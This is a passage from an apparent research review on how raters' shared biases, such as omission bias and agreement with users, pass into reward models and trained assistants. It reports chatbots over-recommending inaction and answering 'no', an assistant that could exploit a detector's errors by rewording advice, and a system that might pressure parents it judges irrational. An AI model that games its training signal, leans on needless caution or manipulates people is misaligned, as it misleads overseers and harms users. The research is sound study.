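The experiment has two larger weaknesses. First, the instructions to agree or correct probably changed the answers' style as well as their content, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule this out. Second, they did not measure the bias statistic in the labels used to train these reward models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that bias in the scores carries over into behaviour, but only the theory supports the claim that raters' bias carries over into the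 scores.

That theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a large departure from it when they examined five features of answers, including length, jargon and flattery. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human preference labels but at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. If the same kind of raters had supplied the model's training labels, a model that matched them exactly would not show this difference. The reward model seems to have relied on easily recognized features more than people do, so its scores can contain a bias the raters never had or exaggerate one they did have.

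### What carries over to moral biases

Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users, not moral biases, so their 30–40% figure can't be used to estimate how many moral questions have a reward gap in favour of inaction. Their conditions on covariance and rank also apply to moral biases, because they hold for any measurable behaviour. A researcher could repeat the experiment with "advises leaving things alone" in place of "agrees with the user".

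The result would be harder to interpret. The factual questions had known answers, so agreeing with the user's mistake was always a failure. But advice to leave things alone is sometimes right, so a reward model that favours it on a particular question may have learned a bias or may be scoring it correctly.

Lee and colleagues address this by testing AI models with mirrored scenarios, such as the two versions of the injured deer story. They count a model as showing omission bias only if it recommends inaction in both versions, even though the outcomes are opposite. If it recommends action in both, they count it as showing action bias.

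The same idea would work for reward models. Let D₁ be the mean reward gap in favour of inaction in the first version, where inaction spares the deer, and D₂ the gap in the second, where inaction lets the friend kill it. If the leaning towards inaction is equally strong in both versions,

leaning towards inaction = (D₁ + D₂)/2

preference for killing the deer = (D₂ − D₁)/2

If the gaps were 0.5 and 2.5, the reward model would have a leaning of 1.5 towards inaction and a preference of 1.0 for ending the deer's suffering, the same sizes as in the vaccine case. A researcher who looked only at the first version would see a gap of 0.5 and might conclude that the reward model favored sparing the deer, when it scores that outcome lower.

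The two biases may also call for different ways of collecting labels. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes reward agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that this is worst when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers, and that having someone else label them would reduce the bias, but they have not tested this. Balancing the questions between opposing opinions would not reduce the bias toward agreement, since a rater can favour agreement with the user on either side of an issue. Independent raters would help much less with omission bias, because they would probably share it.

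### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a shared bias could come from working conditions rather than from a stable feature of moral judgment. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate the user's feelings without reservation and put off practical advice. Raters who work for the same contractor and see the same disturbing material could shift in this direction together.

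This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no data to test it. The published evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label harmful material. It is unclear how often the people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their choices.

The paper traces how a small shift would spread if it existed. In its main illustration, strained labels move the overall preference for comforting answers from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this shift exactly adds 0.12 to the reward for such answers. Training at strength β then multiplies their odds by e^(0.12β). If nothing else separates the two answers, an assistant that started with even odds would choose the comforting one 62% of the time at β = 4 and about 77% at β = 10. The shift of 3 percentage points in the labels becomes a shift of 12 or 27 in the assistant's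 behaviour.

Unlike omission bias, an effect of strain should vary with the material raters label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. They also predict that assistants trained on the labels favor such answers mainly in conversations about grief, abuse or loneliness, and hardly at all in neutral ones. A company with records of who labelled what, and when, could check the first prediction. Outsiders can check the second, but a positive result could have other causes, such as a company deliberately making its assistant warmer.

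### Comparing noise and bias in simulations

An experiment that adds equal amounts of bias and noise to a set of ratings should show whether bias is more harmful. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) come close to this design in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They had an AI model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rate answers from 0 to 10. They then trained small models to predict these simulated ratings from the scores of ten AI judges. Without contamination, the predictions explained about 58% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.58).

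The researchers next replaced a growing share of the characters with distorted versions.

| Distortion | Size | Share contaminated | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Up to 3 points either way | 30% | Above 0.50 |
| Systematic bias | Up to 2 points higher or lower | 50% | Below 0.40 |
| Avoiding extreme scores | 0–10 squeezed into 2–8 | 50% | Below 0.40 |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that their models can filter out some noise but struggle with systematic distortions. These figures do not establish that, because the contamination rates differ. Ratings with half their sources distorted should give worse results than ratings with 30% distorted, whatever the type of distortion.

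The simulation's measure of success, R², also exaggerates the harm of this kind of bias. Suppose half the raters add 2 points to every answer, which raises the predictions by 1 point on average. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 2, this alone lowers R² by 1²/2² = 0.25, although every answer keeps its place in the ranking. A reward model trained on comparisons would be unaffected, because a bias that raises both answers equally cancels out. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about omission bias, which raises one kind of answer relative to another.

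*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that a reward model can resist random one-level errors in its labels, but it doesn't test a shared bias. To simulate what they call systematic shift noise, its researchers took labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and moved them one level up or down with equal probability. Errors like these average out, apart from a small effect at the ends of the scale. Even when they moved every label, the reward model's average accuracy on a standard test was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing half the labels with completely random ones was more damaging, and reduced accuracy to 75.7%.

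Wu compared different kinds of error at the same rate by reversing 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. When the reversed labels were chosen at random, a small reward model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on about 20% of new pairs. Disagreement was 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the clearest preferences. It rose to 40% when Wu reversed the closest calls, nearly as high as the 44% that came from reversing half of all labels at random.

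The comparison supports the idea that where errors fall matters as well as how many there are. It did not simulate a moral bias, because the reversed labels did not favour any particular kind of advice. But a slight reluctance to cause harm is most likely to change a rater's choice in close calls, so errors from omission bias may fall where Wu found errors most harmful.

Wu's results for random errors fit the Bradley-Terry calculation well. As more labels became random, the reward model's scores moved closer together. It stopped making confident correct predictions but did not make confident wrong ones more often. With half the labels reversed, choosing the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, as scored by the uncorrupted reward model. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with every increase in the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those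 scores would have seen steady progress.

### How few biased labels it takes

The share of biased labels in a whole dataset can understate the risk they pose. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) studied reward models' preference for formats such as lists, bold type and emojis. It started with a preference dataset stripped of this bias, then added biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the data. The resulting reward models developed substantial format biases, and assistants trained against them learned to exploit those biases.

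So few labels can have such an effect partly because only some pairs are mixed. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, only 200 compare an answer with a list to one without, and raters split evenly on those. A developer then adds 100 mixed pairs in which the list always wins. These are just under 1% of the data, but lists now win 200 of the 300 mixed pairs. If the answers don't differ in any other way, the fitted score for a list rises by 0.69. An assistant that used lists half the time would use them 94% of the time after training at strength 4.

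The same calculation applies to moral advice. If only 300 of a million labels compare advice to act with advice not to act, and raters prefer inaction in 200 of them, those 300 will largely determine how the reward model scores the two kinds of advice.

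## Moral biases in models before and after training on feedback

An assistant could, in theory, have a stronger omission bias (a lean towards inaction) than the people who rated its answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a strong omission bias in chatbots. People who answered the same questions showed a weaker bias, and in one study apparently none, so the chatbots had not simply copied the average person's moral judgment.

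### Four models and 285 people

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models either advised someone or answered as a person would. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, in which the greater good conflicted with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

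*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Rule-following does not explain this result, because a model that simply followed rules would recommend acting whenever inaction broke one.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, though some of this apparent altruism may also have been a preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Their average across the two cases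 is about 75%, compared with 50% for people, and the difference comes from the cases where helping required no action.

These figures also give a rough measure of the models' bias towards inaction. The models chose inaction about 50% of the time when the altruistic option required action, and 99.25% of the time when it did not. If their choices had depended only on the outcome, the two figures would have added up to 100%. They add up to about 149%, while the figures for people add up to roughly 100%.

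### A preference for inaction or for the word "no"

If every question asks "Should I act?", a model that always answers "no" will seem to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues therefore reworded the dilemmas in a second study, with 474 new participants, to see whether answers stayed the same across logically equivalent versions.

404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help. It also answers "no" when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, which contradicts its first answer.

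Two more questions can separate three tendencies. Both are about someone who is already with the roommate when a meeting is due to start.

| Question | Someone who always helps | Someone who always carries on as before | Someone who always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
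| With the roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Each tendency produces a different pattern of answers to the four questions, so a researcher who asks all four can measure how strong each tendency is. Cheung and colleagues found that the models again preferred inaction and that most of them, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no".

The third study tested 491 people and four models on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, while Dolan reports that people showed neither. 404 Media reports an average difference between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

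The bias towards "no" is unlikely to be a human moral error that remained after averaging, because people barely have it. Raters also usually compare whole answers, not a bare "yes" with a bare "no". Some other part of training, or the way models handle short questions, probably produces this bias.

### Before and after chatbot training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only gone through pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Meta, Llama's developer, had trained the second further to work as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had instead received further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

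The pretrained model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and Centaur from people's responses in experiments, but neither showed the strong bias. So learning from what people write or choose does not always produce it. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. On this account, the biases come from what people reward an assistant for saying, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

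The comparison covers only one family of models. It also can't show which step of chatbot training is responsible, because that training combines several, including imitation of example answers and training on preferences. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show no bias, because its answers would not depend on the question. The experiments behind Centaur's training data may not have involved moral dilemmas, so Centaur is only a rough guide to what would happen if a model learned from people's own moral choices.

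In another experiment from 2025, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped fine-tuning datasets between models with different pretraining and measured more than 30 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The researchers concluded that a model's biases come mainly from pretraining, although fine-tuning also affects them.

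Both results could be right. Pretraining could determine most of a model's pattern across 30 biases while chatbot training creates one or two of its own. The swapped datasets also paired instructions with suitable answers rather than comparing answers, so the experiment did not test the effect of preference labels. Pretraining could also leave a hidden tendency that appears only once a model has learned to answer questions directly. But Centaur had also received further training and did not show the bias, so not every kind of further training seems to bring it out.

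### What chatbot training might add

Raters may like cautious advice. Someone who would leave the call to help a roommate might still prefer an assistant that does not tell strangers to take drastic steps. Real preference data only partly support this. Movva and colleagues found that raters in one dataset preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while voters in another strongly disliked refusals. This evidence is also indirect, because refusing a request is different from advising a person to do nothing.

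Company guidelines could have the same effect even if raters have no such preference. A developer might tell raters to choose the less harmful answer, or write example answers in which the assistant avoids recommending anything risky. A model could learn from these that doing nothing is usually safe. Some of this caution may be reasonable in an adviser that hears only one side of a story and cannot check it, but these limits would not justify answering "no" to both wordings of the same question.

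Training might also have amplified a small tilt in the labels. The figures on altruism allow a rough check of how large the tilt would have to be. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, 50% corresponds to 0 and 99.25% to about 4.9. The lean towards inaction raises the second figure and lowers the first by the same amount, so it is half the gap:

lean towards inaction ≈ (4.9 − 0)/2 ≈ 2.4

If the starting model favored neither action nor inaction, training at strength 8 would produce this result from a reward difference of about 0.3. Raters would then have to choose inaction 58% of the time when two answers were otherwise equally good, or 65% of the time if training was at strength 4. The people in the study chose inaction about half the time. Amplification can therefore explain the result only if raters judge an assistant's advice differently from how people make their own choices,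 or if training was strong enough to enlarge a preference too small to notice. The calculation is approximate because it treats an average over four models and many questions as a single choice.

Cheung and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, because the chatbot differs from the pretrained model in all of these ways. It would help to test one model after each step of its training, and to ask the raters what they would do in the same dilemmas.

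The models' preferences do differ from people's in other tests. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which adapts a psychological questionnaire about utilitarian judgment, found consistent moral preferences across 15 models that differed significantly from those of both the public and scholars.

### Answers that change with the format

A model's apparent moral preferences may also come from the format of the question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study that gave AI models the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each question described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. On 50,000 questions, a small Llama 2 chatbot seemed to favour saving larger groups, people of high status and people who were breaking the law, and to prefer swerving over staying on course.

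Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model almost always chose B or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

A model's preference for a label such as "Case 1" can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unbalanced, as they were in the earlier study. If Case 1 saves the larger group in 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to care about saving more people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several features and chose more or less at random. Small changes to the prompt altered the preferences of every model they tested.

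Format still affects models much newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with various amounts of reasoning, in about 1.35 million requests. Huang varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the word "yes" or "no" itself, its position among the options, and a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes.

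Every model showed at least one of these influences, but which one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had an overall score of −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". About three-quarters of this came from the word "no" and the rest from its position as the second option. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed when the answers were A and B, with a score of 0.42, even though its overall score was near zero. The lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in most of their models is therefore not a fixed feature of chatbots.

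Current models can still have stable moral views despite these effects. When Huang let them answer in their own words, 97.5% of the responses clearly chose a course of action, and the views expressed agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course was (a median correlation of 0.87). Format mattered most in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, much as omission bias in people matters most when the harms of acting and not acting are nearly equal.

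Huang measured the effect of format rather than omission bias, so the results are mainly a reason to be careful when interpreting tests of omission bias that rely on yes-or-no answers.

### Omission bias in newer models

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest recent test in October 2026, putting 218 dilemmas to 13 models. Each dilemma has two mirrored versions, like the story of the injured deer. The table shows how often eight of the models recommended inaction in both versions, and how often they recommended action in both. The last column subtracts the second figure from the first to give the overall lean towards inaction.

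| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Lean towards inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 42.7 points |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 points |

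Ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction and three towards action, two of them only slightly. The bias is therefore still common, but not always strong. The 13 models do not include the most capable ones available in late 2026, which may behave differently.

Cheung and colleagues found a preference for inaction in four models, including GPT-4o, but here GPT-4o leaned slightly toward action. The two teams used different dilemmas and may have used different versions of the model. A single test cannot establish that a model has the bias in general.

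The rates would be lower on a more ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had an AI model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the dilemmas where these characters consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Among the eight models in the main experiment, the average rate of inaction in both versions was 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. For the other five models, the figures were 17% and 7.5%. Even the full pool came from a collection of deliberately ambiguous cases.

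The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. It is like asking only the first and third questions about the roommate, for which the last two columns of the table are identical. Some of the measured omission bias could therefore be the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues separated out. It is hard to guess how much, because a bias towards "no" can vary greatly with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered "no" so often in Huang's experiment, answered "no" to both versions of only 18% of these dilemmas.

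In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model was less likely to choose inaction in both versions of a question. The rate was 49% for the small Llama 3.1 model and 11% for the large one. If models only absorbed the bias from their labels, two models with similar training should show similar rates. The difference suggests that small models may have trouble keeping track of the same outcome when the question is reversed, though Lee and colleagues caution that the models may also differ in their training.

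Asking the eight main models to reason briefly, step by step, before answering cut the average rate of inaction in both versions from 30% to 14% and raised the rate of action in both from 6% to 14%. This removed the average lean towards inaction, although individual models still leaned strongly one way or the other. Asking models to imagine the reversed version before giving a final answer instead raised the rate of inaction in both to 57%. A settled moral view should not change this much with the instructions, so the bias in these models probably comes largely from how they arrive at a short verdict.

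An earlier comparison of two OpenAI models also found that o1-mini, which reasons before answering, was more willing to act than GPT-4o. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked each model 1,000 times whether to divert a trolley from five people towards one. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. "Yes" always meant acting, so the difference could reflect a weaker omission bias, a weaker bias towards answering "no" or more weight on the number of deaths.

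### What these tests leave out about numbers

None of these experiments measures scope insensitivity. The o1-mini model almost always chose to save five people rather than one, and the Llama 2 chatbot seemed to favour larger groups until its labels changed. But a model that badly undervalues large numbers can still get such simple rankings right.

Researchers could test for this by adapting the survey about birds and oil ponds. They could ask a model the most it would be worth paying to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, using a separate conversation for each number. Unlike a person, a model with no memory between conversations can answer all three versions independently, so researchers could measure the bias in each model. Running the same test on the pretrained and chatbot versions of one model would show whether chatbot training makes its answers more or less sensitive to the number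 of lives at stake.

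## Whether a shared bias can be separated from a value and corrected

A developer who finds a lean towards inaction in a set of labels may want to remove it and keep everything else the labels express. To do that, the developer has to divide each judgment into what the raters value and how they go wrong. The labels alone do not determine the division, because the same choices fit two descriptions of a rater:

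- The rater wants as few children as possible to die, but has a bias against causing harm by acting.
- The rater believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and applies that belief without any bias.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to separate their biases from their values. They model a person as a reward function, which records how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. All the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner.

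Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The average rating of 60 in the vaccine example fits many combinations of value and bias, including some with a bias towards acting.

| Value that raters place on giving the vaccine | Shared bias | Average rating |
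|---|---|---|
| 70 | −10 | 60 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 45 | +15 | 60 |

Asking about other diseases does not help. Each new question adds one average rating but two unknowns, a value and a bias.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, three of the simplest descriptions of a person are absurd: that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, that they want exactly what they do and never err, and that they want the opposite of everything they do.

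A realistic description is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this point informally, but they also show that every realistic description has a reversed version that is about equally simple. The reverse of a loving parent who makes some mistakes is a parent who wants the child to die and is very bad at bringing it about.

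Hedging doesn't solve the problem either. If every goal is possible, a system with two options can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, which still risks half the largest possible loss.

### Predicting people and improving on them

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2015. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thought working out what the person wants would still be an open problem.

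Perfect prediction lets a system imitate a person but not improve on them. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which behaviour to discard. Ordinary training doesn't provide that model, because it favours accurate predictions, which reproduce the mistakes. Christiano expected human error to be about as hard to describe as all of human behaviour.

He accepted that simple models of error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. The Bradley-Terry model includes a simple error model of this kind, which treats disagreement between raters as random error and everything else as preference. A reluctance that most raters share therefore counts as part of what they want.

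### Who decides what counts as a mistake

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people often recognise one another's mistakes and agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a system could infer the rest from a few such assumptions and enough data.

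A researcher who assumes that the leaning towards inaction and the preference about the deer are the same in both versions of the injured deer story can calculate each of them. But to conclude that the leaning is a mistake, the researcher must also assume that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance, an assumption that Baron accepts and Quinn rejects.

Another approach is to learn people's errors from data. Filan (2020) interviewed Rohin Shah about a paper that tried to learn people's goals and shortcomings together, since nobody knows exactly how people fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that such work has used. One is that people are close to rational, apart from random error. The other is that a system can first study how people plan in cases where it already knows their goals.

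These assumptions could lead to opposite conclusions about the vaccine. If people are nearly rational, a steady reluctance to cause harm is more likely to be a value, since that explanation assumes less irrationality. Cases where people's goals are known might instead point to a bias. For example, some parents might say they care only about their child's survival and still refuse a vaccine that would make it more likely. The developer would then have to assume that the same bias explains refusals by parents who never stated that goal.

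Evidence about how people reach a decision can also help tell a bias from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice matching a confident bet from Bob in a poker game. She might want to win the money, or she might be attracted to Bob and want him to win. If she estimated her chances from her strong cards, she was probably trying to win. If she relied on Bob's confidence and expected to lose, she was probably trying to flatter him.

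Similarly, a rater who opposed the vaccine after misreading 5 deaths as 50 made a mistake by their own standards. Asking raters for their reasons could expose errors like this. But explanations are weaker evidence than seeing the reasoning itself. Wu's raters, for example, defended answers they had not chosen.

Developers cannot leave the assumptions to the raters, because judgments about what is irrational vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which of several risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Assumptions taken from raters would therefore depend on where the raters live and which arguments they have recently heard.

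A wrong assumption could also do more harm than leaving the labels alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that serves an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from that person. If a developer classifies parents' reluctance to vaccinate as a bias, a powerful system might pressure them into vaccinating, on the assumption that this is what they really want. If the reluctance is a value, the system would be overriding it.

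### Looking for disagreement among raters

Some methods look for signs that raters judged by different standards, without deciding which judgments are mistaken. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include a rater's income and how the rater understood the instructions.

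With hidden context, a standard reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is essentially the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

This ranking can differ from a majority vote. For example, raters might rank three answers about the vaccine: one that recommends it, one that advises against it, and one that is too muddled to be useful. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% object so strongly to causing harm that they rank the recommendation last.

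| Answer | Preferred to "vaccinate" | Preferred to "withhold" | Preferred to the muddled answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Withhold | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Muddled | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The recommendation to vaccinate would win a vote against either of the other answers, but advice to withhold the vaccine has the highest average, so the reward model scores it highest. The fitted scores predict that only 42% of raters prefer vaccinating to withholding, although 60% do. A minority's omission bias can therefore decide which answer scores highest, against the majority's preference. This could not happen if the dataset contained only the first two answers, because the Borda count would then match the majority vote.

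Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed. The researchers tested the model on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers combined the two sets, so the method detected the mixture without any information that they had been combined.

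The researchers also tried a cautious rule that ranks each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. The cautious rule reduced this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, while accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 68% to 66%.

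Siththaranjan and colleagues' method would not detect a bias that every rater shares equally. If all raters deduct 10 points from an answer, its range of scores moves down by 10 points without widening. The average score across raters, which the researchers use as a standard of comparison, also falls by 10 points.

The cautious rule could even strengthen a bias that only a minority has. In an earlier example, 30% of raters rated the vaccine 0 and the rest rated it 70 on average, for an overall mean of 49. If every rater gave the opposite advice a 40, the cautious rule would prefer that advice because its lowest ratings are much higher.

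### Penalising an unwanted behaviour

A developer who already knows which behaviour is unwanted can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the behaviour more common:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

Here β is the optimization strength, and m₁ and m₀ are the average training weights of answers with and without the behaviour. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero.

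In the vaccine example at strength 4, the weights were 7.39 for advice against the vaccine and 1 for advice in favour. The penalty is therefore 0.5, which cancels the advantage of advice against the vaccine. The assistant then gives each kind of advice half the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing the increase stays closer to the result of ordinary RLHF. Answers that give the same advice also keep the relative frequencies that ordinary RLHF would give them, so the assistant still learns to prefer the clearer ones.

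This penalty prevents training from worsening the bias, but does not produce the advice that unbiased raters would have taught. With an unbiased reward model, the assistant would have recommended the vaccine 98% of the time, not 50%. A penalty of 1.5, the full size of the raters' leaning, would bring the rate to 98%. The developer could estimate the size of the leaning from mirrored questions like the deer story, but would again have to assume that the leaning is an error.

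The penalty also needs a detector, a program that recognises the unwanted behaviour. To penalise agreement with mistaken users, a developer must know when the user is wrong. For omission bias, the developer must know when advice to do nothing is wrong, and that is usually the moral question the raters were supposed to help answer. Penalising all advice to do nothing would also discourage it when it is right.

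Even a good detector makes mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training can exploit them. For example, an assistant might stop telling parents to refuse the vaccine and instead describe at length how other parents decided to wait. Earlier research reduced agreement with users by penalising it, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version of the penalty.

### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

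A small set of trusted labels can reveal a bias without a detector. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has a few human labels and many cheap ones from an AI model, called the teacher. The teacher's errors are persistent, so adding more of its labels doesn't average them away. But if the teacher also labels the examples that people labelled, the developer can measure the difference between the two sets of labels and use it to correct the rest of the teacher's labels.

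For an average rating, the simplest form of the correction is

corrected average = teacher's average on all items + a × (human average − teacher's average on the shared items)

Setting *a* to 1 removes all of the teacher's bias relative to people, but it also adds the noise of a small human sample. Setting *a* to 0 avoids that noise and keeps all the bias. ABC-Align looks for the best compromise, which is approximately

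a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in those labels that the teacher's labels cannot account for. The method applies this correction to each step of training instead of to an average rating, and estimates the best setting as it goes.

The table shows the typical error with 50 human labels and S = 400.

| Teacher's bias | Best value of *a* | No correction | Full correction | Best correction |
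|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.93 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

In the first section's example, even 10,000 raters with a shared bias of −10 left a typical error of 10 points. Fifty trusted labels could reduce that error to less than 3 points if they are free of the bias.

In Frankel and colleagues' experiments, the trusted labels were ordinary human labels, so the target included any bias that people share. If people rate the vaccine 60 on average and the teacher rates it 56, a full correction raises the result to 60. But if the correct rating is 70 and the teacher gives 66, the same correction lowers the result to 60 and makes it less accurate.

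The experiments tested how well a reward model predicted human choices. In the hardest setting, only 1% of the labels were human, and the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the teacher's labels. The reward model predicted 77% of choices correctly when trained with ABC-Align, compared with 70% with the next best method and 64% when trained on the human labels alone.

Other tests used 5% human labels and teachers whose errors were not random. When the teacher was a small reward model that tended to disagree with people about length and formatting, ABC-Align's accuracy was 76%, compared with 72% for the next best method. ABC-Align also beat training on human labels alone, by 71% to 66%, when the teacher's labels were no better than chance, so the information in those labels can hardly explain the gain. All these tests counted agreement with human labels as accuracy, so a model would score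 higher for learning a bias that people share.

A developer could choose the trusted set more carefully, for example by using labels from people who have studied the arguments on both sides. The developer might be able to afford fifty or a few hundred such labels even if a whole dataset would be too expensive. But choosing whom to trust requires a view about whose moral judgment is better.

### Why AI judges may not be independent

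Developers might hope to escape human biases by having AI judges check the labels. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model a checker who asks a series of judges, human or AI, whether a label is correct. The chance that a judge supports the label is

σ(w + d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The number w measures how well judges distinguish right labels from wrong ones, and d measures how strongly a shared bias pushes them towards the label. If no bias is active, d is zero.

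When d is twice w, a wrong label that the bias favours gets as much support as a right label with no bias. For example, if w is 1 and d is 2, 73% of judges support the label in both cases. Adding more judges of the same kind does not help distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a checker is 60% confident that a label is right and thinks there is a 30% chance that a bias of this kind is active. Fifteen of 20 judges then support the label. The checker's confidence rises to 99.997% if the checker treats the judges as independent, but only to 78% if the checker allows for the bias. More judges splitting the same way would not change the 78% much. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the bias is stronger than the judges' ability (d greater than w), a checker who ignores it eventually becomes almost certain of a wrong label.

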